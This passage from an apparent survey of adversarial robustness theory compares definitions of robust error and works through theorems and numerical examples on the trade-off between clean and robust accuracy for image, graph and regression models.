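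The two-point example from the previous section had a hard label of class 1 at both inputs, so it has to be changed to show the difference. Let the true probability of class 1 be 0.9 at A and 0.3 at B. The Bayes classifier now predicts 1 at A and 0 at B, and its clean error is 20%. Its conventional robust error is 100%, because the attacker can always switch to the input where the prediction contradicts the label. A classifier that predicts 1 everywhere has a clean error and a robust error of 40%. Minimising the conventional robust error therefore leads to the constant classifier, whose clean accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than the Bayes classifier's.

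If $g$ is the Bayes classifier, the attacker is not allowed to swap A and B, because the swap changes the true answer. Both classifiers therefore have zero adversarial risk, and the sum is 20% for the Bayes classifier and 40% for the constant one for any $\lambda$.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 generalises this. If $g$ is a Bayes classifier and $f$ may be any function, then for every $\lambda \ge 0$, every minimiser of $R(f) + \lambda R_{\text{adv}}(f)$ is a Bayes classifier.

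For the 0-1 error, the proof compares an arbitrary classifier $f$ with $g$. If the two disagree on a set of inputs that has positive probability, $f$ gives the less probable label there, so its clean error is strictly higher. The adversarial risk of $g$ is zero because the attacker may use only perturbations that leave the output of $g$ unchanged. The adversarial risk of $f$ is at least zero because the attacker can always choose $\delta = 0$. The total for $f$ is therefore strictly higher, so $f$ cannot be a minimiser.

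This argument does not depend on $\epsilon$ or on the data, and would hold even if the attacker could turn any photograph into any other. The trade-off disappears because the definition removes every case that could count against the Bayes classifier, so the theorem is only as convincing as the definition. Under hard-label invariance, which Pang and colleagues assume, the new condition excludes nothing, and Suggala and colleagues proved that the minimisers under the conventional definition are then Bayes classifiers too.

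The second half of the theorem covers the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes). It assumes that the true probability of each class is always at least a fixed distance $\gamma$ from one half. If a minimiser made some wrong decisions, we could take every input where its score for the true answer is below $\ln\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}$, the log-odds of a probability of $\tfrac12+\gamma$, and move the score part of the way up to that level. This would lower the ordinary loss. It would not raise the adversarial term, because the loss would drop at least as much at the worst allowed neighbour as at the input itself. A minimiser therefore makes no wrong decisions, but its probabilities may still be wrong, which is the fault that SCORE addresses.

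### When the reference is not the Bayes classifier

Suggala and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that in many tasks people both supply the labels and judge what counts as robust. If the reference supplies the labels, its rule is the most accurate one by construction. The assumption fails if, for example, the reference is a radiologist but the labels on medical scans come from later biopsies.

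In that case the trade-off returns. The clean error favours the Bayes classifier, the adversarial risk favours the reference, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. In the modified example, suppose the reference is a person who cannot tell A from B and answers class 1 to both. The attacker may now swap them freely. The Bayes classifier agrees with the person at A but gives a different answer at B, so its adversarial risk is 50% and its total is $0.2 + 0.5\lambda$. The person's rule has a total of 0.4. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4, the minimiser is the person's rule, which has a clean accuracy 20 points below that of the Bayes classifier.

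This case matters for images because researchers choose small perturbation budgets so that people will not notice the change. If photographs contain cues that predict the label but are too faint to see, using human judgment as the reference brings back the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

### What the definition leaves to training

Theorem 1 has an odd consequence. If only one Bayes decision rule exists, ordinary training with unlimited data would already find it, and nobody would need adversarial training. Suggala and colleagues give three reasons why it is still needed, using data in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud:

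- A linear classifier restricted to half of the input coordinates can come within 10 points of the best clean error and still have an adversarial risk above 95%, even when it is the most accurate classifier of its kind.
- A classifier can be within 2 points of the best clean error and have an adversarial risk of at least 95%. It puts a tiny weight on each of many irrelevant coordinates, which hardly matters on average, but the attacker can push all of them in the harmful direction at once.
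- If the data occupy only a thin slice of the input space, many rules are equally accurate on real inputs and differ off the slice. Gradient descent from a random start then tends to find a Bayes classifier that is not robust.

They offered no algorithm for minimising the new risk, and suggested either querying the reference directly or replacing it with a network trained on plenty of related data. A similar problem stopped Pang and colleagues from minimising SCORE, but this one is easier because a developer would need to know only whether the true answer has changed, not the true probabilities.

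### A budget that varies from input to input

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, objected to using one perturbation budget for all inputs. They gave an example with four points in a plane. Two points of opposite classes on the left are 0.2 apart, and two on the right are 1.1 apart. No classifier can be robust at both left points with a budget above 0.1. But a budget of 0.1 allows the decision boundary to pass as close as 0.1 to a point on the right, where it could stay 0.55 away from both points. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently made the same objection.

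Chowdhury and Urner replace the fixed $\epsilon$-ball with the largest ball around $x$ on which the Bayes classifier predicts a single label. A classifier makes an error at $x$ if it gets the label wrong or if its prediction changes anywhere in that ball. Where there is no data, they assign the Bayes classifier the label of the nearest region that has data. The Bayes classifier's prediction never changes within the ball, so its robust error equals its clean error, and no classifier can do better. Chowdhury and Urner concede that this is technically not a valid loss function, because computing it requires knowing the Bayes classifier.

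They also bounded how much a fixed perturbation budget can raise clean error under the conventional definition. If only 1% of inputs lie within the budget of the Bayes classifier's decision boundary, the most robust classifier's clean error is at most one percentage point above the minimum. But if the budget is even slightly too large for the data, the most robust and the most accurate classifier can disagree on half of all inputs.

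In practice, they estimate the ball from the training set by giving each example a radius of $c$ times its distance to the nearest example with a different label. Here $c$ is at most one half, so balls with different labels never overlap. The developer then adds random points from each ball to the training data, with the label of the centre. They proved that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, still approaches zero clean error on such data if every input has only one possible label. The proof requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $3^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 dimensions, that factor exceeds $10^{1400}$. Assuming a single possible label also rules out ambiguous images like the blurred photograph that is 80% likely to show a cat. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with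 Accuracy* (2022), their fuller treatment, keeps the same guarantee under the same assumption.

### Robustness past the point where the label changes

Excluding label-changing perturbations means that a correct change of answer no longer counts as an error, but neither does a failure to change the answer when the class changes. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the classifier that always answers 1 has zero adversarial risk, although the class changes between A and B.

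Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) named this failure over-robustness in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation database, using each node's features and links. The attacker adds or removes links. People can't tell by looking at a large graph whether such a change alters a node's true label, so that question is harder to dismiss than it is with photographs.

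They take the reference classifier $g$ from Suggala and colleagues and define an over-robust example, the opposite of an adversarial example, as a perturbation that changes the answer of $g$ but not that of the classifier $f$ being evaluated, where the two agreed beforehand. The constant classifier never has adversarial examples but can have over-robust ones. In the two-point example, its over-robust error is 50%, and the Bayes classifier's is zero.

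Their theorem has the same form as that of Suggala and colleagues. If $g$ is a Bayes classifier and the available models include a Bayes classifier, then any of these models that minimises the clean error plus non-negative multiples of the adversarial and over-robust errors is a Bayes classifier. The clean error has to stay in the sum because a classifier that is wrong on every input scores zero on both robust errors, which count only inputs that it classified correctly before the perturbation. The theorem's setting is new, since the label of a new node depends on the whole graph and the examples are not independent.

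Gosch and colleagues also measured how often new links change a node's most probable class. They could do this because they generated the graphs from a known distribution and so knew the Bayes classifier. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with links about four times as common within a class as between classes. When the two classes' features were one standard deviation apart, one new link to the other class changed the most probable class of 9.1% of test nodes, and three new links changed it for 46.8%. When the features were very informative, at five standard deviations apart, three new links changed it for only 1.7%.

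Every graph neural network they tested was over-robust. For a standard one, with features half a standard deviation apart, 30.3% of its measured robustness to a weak attack was beyond the point where the true class had changed. Under a stronger attack, the figure was 11.4%. Feeding the known labels of neighbouring nodes into the prediction reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. When the attack was strong enough, the conventional and new definitions ranked the networks in the same order, so the older measurements still have some value.

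These percentages do not apply to photographs. A node in these graphs has about four links, so adding three nearly doubles its neighbourhood, whereas a change of 8/255 per colour value in a photograph is barely visible.

### Correcting the label instead

The relabelling method of Dong and colleagues is close to the suggestion that a trained network could replace the reference, although it excludes no perturbations. They soften the adversarially trained network's probabilities with a "temperature" $T$ and mix them with the original label. They choose $T$ and the mixing weight to fit a validation set of perturbed images, which gave a weight of 0.8 on the network's probabilities for CIFAR-10.

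On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the new method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point of training from 47.35% to 49.05%, and clean accuracy from 82.67% to 84.26%. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 41.42% with ordinary adversarial training but only to 48.80% with the new method. Both accuracies also rose on CIFAR-100, but clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell by a quarter of a percentage point. Much of the gain in robust accuracy comes simply from using a network's predictions as labels, since an earlier version with fixed settings had already reached 48.76% on CIFAR-10.

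The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Dong and colleagues prove that some temperature and some mixing weight bring the new label at least as close to the truth as the original prediction, but leaving the prediction unchanged satisfies both statements. Their bound on how far the adversarially trained network is from the true probabilities includes a term that grows with the perturbation budget and does not shrink with more data, which is consistent with the persistent error in the original two-point example. The validation labels also come from the unperturbed images, and nobody knows the true labels after perturbation.

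The definitions compare as follows.

| Definition | Perturbations that count | Label taken as right at the perturbed input | Proven result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional robust error | All in $B(x)$ | The label of the original input | Minimisers of the 0-1 version are Bayes classifiers if the true hard label is constant over $B(x)$ |
| SCORE, Pang and colleagues | All in $B(x)$ | The true label distribution there | Only models that match the true distribution throughout the perturbation sets reach zero |
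| Suggala and colleagues | Those in $B(x)$ that leave the reference's answer unchanged | The reference's answer | Every minimiser of the joint objective is a Bayes classifier if the reference is one |
| Chowdhury and Urner | Those in the largest ball where the Bayes classifier gives one answer | The Bayes classifier's answer | The Bayes classifier's robust error equals its clean error; nearest-neighbour learning still works if labels are certain |
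| Gosch and colleagues | All allowed changes to the graph, with separate errors for those that change the reference's answer and those that do not | The reference's answer there | Every minimiser of the joint objective is a Bayes classifier if the reference is one |
| Dong and colleagues | All in $B(x)$ | The true label distribution there, estimated by a trained network | A lower bound on the share of wrong training labels; nothing about the trade-off |

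## The case that the conflict is inherent

Several theorems show that for some kinds of data no classifier has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data and an unrestricted model. They all use the conventional definition of robust error. Reworking their examples under SCORE and the other redefinitions shows which theorems depend on that definition.

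### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known theorem comes from Tsipras and colleagues. Their artificial task has two equally common classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

The weak features are independent normal random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other. With $d=900$ weak features and $\eta=0.1$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 54% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.87% of the time. With $p=0.95$, the strong feature matches it 95% of the time.

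An attacker allowed to change every feature by up to $\epsilon=0.2$ can subtract $0.2y$ from each weak feature. This shifts the feature's mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, which is the mean for the other class. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign.

Theorem 2.1 applies to any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$. If $\epsilon\ge 2\eta$, its robust accuracy is at most

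$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the cap on robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature gets 95% clean and robust accuracy, which is exactly the bound at $\delta=0.05$.

The proof works because attacked inputs of one class look exactly like clean inputs of the other. Let $u$ be the probability that the classifier errs on a clean input whose strong feature is right, and $v$ the probability that it errs on a clean input whose strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two classes. Its clean error is $pu+(1-p)v$. Attacking the weak features of a class $+1$ input whose strong feature is right makes it look like a clean class $-1$ input whose strong feature is wrong.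 The classifier answers $+1$ on such inputs with probability $v$, which is wrong for the clean input but right for the attacked one. By the same argument, it answers correctly with probability $u$ on an attacked input whose strong feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore $pv+(1-p)u$, which is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}$ times the clean error because $p\ge\tfrac12$.

The argument does not involve training, so better algorithms or more data cannot remove the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the Bayes classifier is not robust on this task, and they call the trade-off a trait of the data distribution. They also show that when the classifier is linear and the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta\ge 4/\sqrt d$), ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only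 the strong feature.

### The same task under the redefinitions

The Bayes classifier combines the features by adding up log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one class is than the other. The 900 weak features contribute an average of $2\cdot 900\cdot 0.1^2=18$ in favour of the true class, with a standard deviation of 6. The strong feature adds or subtracts $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94. After the attack, the weak features contribute $-18$ on average, so even when the strong feature points to the original class, the log-odds of that class average about $-15$. Among clean inputs that look like this, the original label would be wrong about 3.5 million times for every time it was right.

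The attacker can reverse the true hard label in this way for more than 99% of inputs, so the task violates the hard-label invariance that Pang and colleagues assume. The Bayes classifier still makes no errors under the 0-1 version of SCORE. The table compares the Bayes classifier with the two simpler classifiers. The last column gives adversarial risk as Suggala and colleagues define it, with the Bayes classifier as the reference.

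| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Conventional robust accuracy | Inputs with no error under 0-1 SCORE | Adversarial risk, Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | 0.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 95% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0.6% | 0% |

SCORE reverses the conventional ranking of the Bayes classifier and the strong-feature classifier. The strong-feature classifier keeps its answer when the true label changes, and SCORE counts that as an error. Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, neither classifier has any robustness error, so the Bayes classifier ranks higher because of its clean accuracy.

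The averaging classifier shows that an accurate classifier can still have high robust error under the redefinitions. It is only 0.08 percentage points less accurate than the Bayes classifier, but an attacker can push the weak features just past zero, where the strong feature should still determine the answer. This changes the averaging classifier's answer but not the true one, so the classifier's adversarial risk is about 95%.

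### Whether the attacked input has a new label

A defender of the redefinitions can argue that the theorem uses the wrong label for attacked inputs. A classifier that labeled these inputs $+1$ would also have to label clean inputs that look identical $+1$, though those almost always belong to class $-1$. On this view, the Bayes classifier has low robust accuracy only because the attacker has turned one class into the other.

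The opposite view is that the redefinition excuses a real weakness. The odds of 3.5 million to one describe clean data, not attacked inputs. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from its floor area. If the owner builds an extension, the price rises, and the prediction should rise too. If the owner only writes a larger number on the form, the price stays the same, and the prediction should not change. The probability of a price given the number on the form, estimated from honest forms, does not apply to the false one.

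Attacks on photographs resemble the falsified form, since changing the pixels does not change the animal photographed. This favours the conventional label when the concern is security. But the theorem may still not describe photographs, because the size of the conflict depends on $p$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gives up at most $1-p$ of clean accuracy. If the features that survive the attack identified the class with certainty, this classifier would have perfect clean and robust accuracy, and the conflict would disappear. To keep the true hard label unchanged on a typical attacked input, the strong feature would need log-odds above 18, so it could be wrong at most about once in 66 million inputs.

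Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, whether robustness and accuracy conflict depends on the choice of reference classifier. If the reference is a person who sees only the strong feature, the attacker may change the weak features freely, and the adversarial risk of the Bayes classifier rises from zero to about 94%. The strong-feature classifier then has a lower total risk than the Bayes classifier if the weight $\lambda$ on robustness exceeds about 0.05.

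SCORE also has a practical problem on this task, because Pang and colleagues still measure robust accuracy in the usual way, against the original labels. A network with a perfect SCORE would make the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, so its robust accuracy would be 0.6%.

### Signs of weak features in real data

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in MNIST, using linear classifiers that distinguish fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the label. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a cutoff set by the attacker's budget. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only a few strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robust accuracy.

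This supports their account of which features a robust classifier drops, but it does not show that a conflict exists for the best possible classifier, since linear classifiers are far from the best on MNIST. On the full ten-digit task, adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) lowered a small network's clean accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.99%.

They also tested two other explanations of the drop in clean accuracy. The first was that adversarial training neglects unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy and adversarial training gave 79.57%. Training on half clean and half attacked images raised clean accuracy to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. The second was a shortage of data. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on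 MNIST, but became harmful as the training set grew. If a shortage of data were the whole cause, one would expect the harm to shrink with more data. But their largest training sets were the standard ones, which may still be too small for robust learning.

### Labels that alternate within the budget

Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler example when they introduced TRADES. The input is a single number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They divide this range into intervals of length $\epsilon$ and label them $-1$ and $+1$ alternately. The input fully determines the label, but the attacker can move almost any input into a neighbouring interval with the opposite label.

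The Bayes classifier follows the intervals and a constant classifier always answers $+1$. Their errors under the different definitions are as follows.

| Error | Bayes classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0% | 50% |
| Conventional robust error | 100% | 50% |
| 0-1 version of SCORE | 0% | 100% |
| Clean error plus adversarial risk, Suggala and colleagues | 0% | 50% |
| Robust error with a varying budget, Chowdhury and Urner | 0% | 50% |
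| Over-robust error, Gosch and colleagues | 0% | 50% |

The constant classifier has the lower robust error only under the conventional definition. Minimizing the TRADES objective gives the Bayes classifier when the weight $\beta$ is near zero and the constant classifier when $\beta$ is very large.

The case for the conventional label is weaker in this example than in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. In their task, the strong feature survives the attack, and a classifier can still recover the original label 95% of the time. In this example, an attacked input contains no usable information about the original input, and the constant classifier's 50% is no better than guessing. The example proves that a conflict can exist in principle, but a developer with such data would conclude that the budget was too large for the task.

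### Two overlapping classes

The examples so far are extreme, because the attacker can change the true label of nearly every input. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied a more ordinary case, in which each class forms a round Gaussian cloud and the clouds overlap. The class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, class $+1$ makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, and the attacker may move an input by a total distance of $\epsilon$, which is smaller than the length of $\mu$. They proved that an optimal robust classifier is

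$$\hat y^*(x)=\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(x^\top\mu\,\big(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|_2\big)-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\Big).$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is the Bayes classifier. An attacker has the same effect as moving the two means closer together by $\epsilon$ each.

The result holds for all classifiers, including neural networks, and for any amount of data. The proof relies on the fact that, of all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when its border moves outwards by $\epsilon$. For any classifier, the proof replaces the region where it wrongly rejects class $+1$ with a half-space of the same probability, and does the same for class $-1$. This doesn't increase either class's robust error. The two half-spaces together cover the whole space, so shrinking them until they only touch gives a linear classifier that is at least as good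 as the original on both clean and robust error. The problem then reduces to choosing a threshold on a line.

If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the two classifiers are the same, so there is no trade-off even though the true hard label changes near the boundary. With means one standard deviation from the centre and $\epsilon=0.5$, about 24% of inputs are within the attacker's reach of the boundary. The Bayes classifier has 84.1% clean accuracy and 69.1% robust accuracy. No classifier does better on either, so the 15-point gap is not a trade-off.

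If one class is rarer, the best thresholds differ. Dobriban and colleagues plotted the case in which the mean has length 1, $\pi=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. Their formulas give these values:

| Classifier | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Conventional robust accuracy | Inputs with an error under 0-1 SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Best conventional robust classifier | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 21% |
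| Always the common class | none | 80.0% | 80.0% | 25% |

The robust classifier loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.2 points of robust accuracy. This happens because it assigns more of the ambiguous region to the common class, since mistakes on that class affect more inputs.

Under SCORE the Bayes classifier again makes no errors, but here it is harder to argue that the original label has become wrong. The attacker can change the true log-odds by at most 1, for example by lowering the probability of class $+1$ from 62% to 38%. The hard label changes, but the original label is still plausible. The 0-1 version of SCORE treats this change the same as a reversal of odds of millions to one.

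The proof covers every classifier only for this kind of attacker and round clouds. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that a linear classifier is still the best of all classifiers when the features are correlated and the classes unequal. For an attacker who may change every feature by $\epsilon$, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, Dobriban and colleagues found only the best robust linear classifier. It subtracts $\epsilon$ from the size of each feature's mean and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than $\epsilon$ in size. In the 900-feature example, it would drop the weak features once $\epsilon$ reached 0.1, half of what the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires. Against this attacker, the conflict remains even when the classes are equal.

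### A third class

Dobriban and colleagues proved that when three classes lie in a row, the best robust classifier can ignore the middle class. Their proof covers only classifiers that divide the line into at most three intervals. They note that classifiers of this form are optimal without an attacker, but they do not prove that this holds with one.

Suppose the class means are $-1$, 0 and 1 and the outer classes are equally common. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier never predicts the middle class if that class makes up less than about 23% of the data. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the formulas give a cutoff of about 42% for the best robust classifier. If the middle class makes up 40% of the data, the best robust classifier gets every member of it wrong. Its clean accuracy is 50.5%, compared with 57.8% for the Bayes classifier. Its robust accuracy is 43.5%, compared with 37.6% for the Bayes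 classifier.

At the cutoff, a classifier that drops the middle class and one that almost always gives the middle answer have the same robust accuracy, about 42%, but their clean accuracies are about 49% and 46%. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples of such ties, in which equally robust optimal classifiers differ in clean accuracy. Choosing the one with the highest clean accuracy could reduce the trade-off without changing the definition of robust error.

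### Linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, considered a problem with no classes. The response is $y=\langle x,\theta_0\rangle+w$, where the features $x$ are independent standard normal numbers, $\theta_0$ holds the true coefficients and $w$ is noise with variance $\sigma_0^2$. A linear model with coefficients $\theta$ has an expected squared error of $s^2=\sigma_0^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. An attacker who may move $x$ by a distance $\epsilon$ can shift the prediction by $\epsilon\|\theta\|$ in the direction that makes the error larger, so the expected worst-case error is

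$$s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\|\theta\|\,s+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

Large coefficients help the attacker, so the models with the best combinations of ordinary and worst-case error all have the form $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$, the true coefficients shrunk by a common factor. If the noise variance and the length of $\theta_0$ are both 1 and $\epsilon=0.5$, the model with the lowest worst-case error has coefficients about 52% as large as the true ones. Shrinking the coefficients this much raises ordinary error from 1 to 1.23 and lowers worst-case error from 2.05 to 1.76.

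These formulas are exact and hold for any amount of data or computing power. Javanmard and colleagues describe the resulting curve as a limit on any algorithm, but their proof covers only algorithms that produce a linear model.

The regression result is the clearest case of the mismatch that Pang and colleagues describe. When the attacker moves $x$, the true average response also moves, by up to $\epsilon\|\theta_0\|$, but the worst-case error still compares the prediction with the old response. If the error instead compared the prediction at $x+\delta$ with the true average response at $x+\delta$, the true coefficients would have zero error and the conflict would disappear. As in the floor-area example, the new comparison is appropriate when the extension is real, and the old one when the form has been falsified.

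The same paper found that adversarial training lowers ordinary error when there are fewer examples than coefficients, and raises it when there are many more examples than coefficients. This agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues saw on MNIST.

In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) extended the analysis to two Gaussian classes. They calculated the exact clean and robust accuracy that adversarial training gives a linear classifier when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features. With enough data that no linear classifier separates the training examples with the required margin, training against an attacker limited in the total distance it can move an input improves clean accuracy. Training against an attacker limited in how much it can change each feature first improves clean accuracy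 and then lowers it as the limit grows. These results describe one training method, and the paper does not determine the best possible trade-off for a given amount of data.

### Which theorems need the true label to change

Under hard-label invariance, the Bayes classifier has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. A theorem that proves a conflict with unlimited data, and allows the Bayes classifier, must therefore use a distribution in which the true hard label changes inside $B(x)$. The results of Tsipras and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Dobriban and colleagues all do this. However, such a label change does not always cause a trade-off, since there is none for the two equally common Gaussian classes.

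Chowdhury and Urner's bound also limits the size of the conflict. For these theorems to explain the entire ten-point loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least 10% of photographs would have to be within 8/255 per colour value of an image with a different hard label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, however, argues that overlap between classes limits robust accuracy.

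Other results hold even if the hard label does not change. The regression theorem requires only that the response vary with the input. Nakkiran's theorem concerns models too simple to be both accurate and robust. In results about training with limited data, the trade-off has another cause.

| Result | What the proof covers | Must the true label change in $B(x)$? | Best classifier or model under SCORE |
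|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | All classifiers | Yes; it changes for over 99% of inputs in the example with 900 weak features | Bayes classifier |
| Zhang and colleagues | One constructed example | Yes; it changes for almost every input | Bayes classifier |
| Dobriban and colleagues, two unequal classes | All classifiers, for a total-distance limit | Yes, near the boundary | Bayes classifier |
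| Dobriban and colleagues, three classes | Classifiers made of intervals | Yes, near the boundaries | Bayes classifier |
| Javanmard and colleagues, regression | Linear models | There is no hard label, but the true response must change | True coefficients |
| Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, classification | Linear classifiers from adversarial training | Not in general; limited data can also cause the effect | Bayes classifier, which limited data may not reveal |

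Pang and colleagues accept hard-label invariance for CIFAR-10. If they are right, the classification theorems for unlimited data cannot explain the drop in clean accuracy there, and the cause must be the surrogate loss, the amount of data or the limits of the model.

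## The case that limited data or limited models cause the conflict

Under hard-label invariance, the Bayes classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust, even by the conventional definition of robust error. Adversarially trained networks may therefore lose accuracy only because no setting of their weights comes close to this classifier, or because there is too little training data to identify it.

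### Models too simple to be robust

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a task for which some classifier is both accurate and robust, but no linear classifier is. Each input has $n$ features, each $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature independently matches the label with probability 0.51. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5.

With 40,000 features, a linear classifier that reports the sign of their sum misclassifies about 0.003% of clean inputs. The sum is typically about 800 in the direction of the right label, but the attacker can shift it by 20,000, so the classifier has almost no robust accuracy. Rounding each feature to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ before summing undoes the attack, so the robust error equals the clean error of 0.003%.

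Nakkiran also proved a trade-off among linear classifiers that add up some subset of the features. For each budget there is a constant $\gamma$ such that every classifier of this kind satisfies

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) + R_{\text{nat}}(f)^{\gamma} \ge 1,$$

where $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error and $R_{\text{nat}}$ the clean error. The proof compares two probabilities for a classifier that adds up $k$ features. Its clean error is at least $0.49^k$, the chance that all $k$ features are wrong. It withstands an attacker with a budget of 0.5 only if more than three quarters of the features match the label, and the chance of that also shrinks exponentially with $k$. Adding features therefore lowers the smallest possible clean error and the largest possible robust accuracy together.

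For a budget of 0.5, the argument gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.16, so a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 48% robust accuracy. The true figure is far lower, because reaching 1% clean error takes a sum of about 13,500 features, which has almost no robust accuracy. Nakkiran states the result for budgets from 0.01 to 1, but the lower limit should be 0.02, the average advantage of a feature ($0.51-0.49$). With a smaller budget, the sum of all the features still predicts the label under attack.

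This trade-off does not depend on how robust error is defined. Any two distinct inputs differ by 2 in at least one feature, so their perturbation sets do not overlap, and the true label distribution can be constant within each set. SCORE and the conventional error then agree, and both penalise the linear classifier.

Rounding adds very little complexity to a linear model, so Nakkiran gave another example in which robustness requires an enormous amount. The label is a random function $g$ of $n$ bits, and the input contains the bits plus one extra feature that reveals the label but is small enough for the attacker to erase. A classifier that reads the extra feature is always right on clean inputs. A robust classifier has to compute $g$ from the bits, and a random function has no pattern that would simplify this. With 100 bits, a table of its values has about $10^{30}$ entries, and any classifier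 that runs in far fewer steps is wrong on about half of the attacked inputs.

Nakkiran presents these as proofs that the explanation is possible, but offers no evidence that photographs behave this way. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) argued that they do not. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of its training images correctly even under attack, which suggests that networks are flexible enough. But fitting 50,000 images and slightly perturbed versions of them is easier than being robust on every photograph. In Nakkiran's second example, a lookup table of the training examples would pass the same test but fail on new inputs. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks were more robust, up to a point, so model size probably plays some part.

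### Robust accuracy needs more examples

The same CIFAR-10 figures point to a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that fitted its training images under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images, compared with about 87% clean accuracy. Most of the network's resistance to attack did not carry over to new images.

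"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" studies the effect in a model with two Gaussian classes, whose means are $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 in size. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation of at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example, used as the estimate of the class mean, is enough for a clean error below 1%.

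Suppose there are 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 image, with means of $+1$ or $-1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 4. A classifier built from one example has a clean error of about 0.05%, but its robust error is about 48% if the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.3. A classifier built from the true means would have almost no error of either kind, so the data distribution does not force a conflict. The robust error is high because one example gives only a rough estimate of the means, and the attacker exploits the estimation error in all 3,072 features. Averaging four examples lowers the robust error to about 0.3%.

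The gap between one example and four is small, but it grows with the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues proved that about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for robust learning with a budget of $\epsilon$, and that no learning algorithm, linear or otherwise, does appreciably better than guessing with fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

The proof of the lower bound treats $\theta$ as an unknown to be estimated from the examples. With few noisy examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is close to zero in every feature. As long as no feature of the estimate exceeds $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from each new input of one class and add it to each new input of the other. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples.

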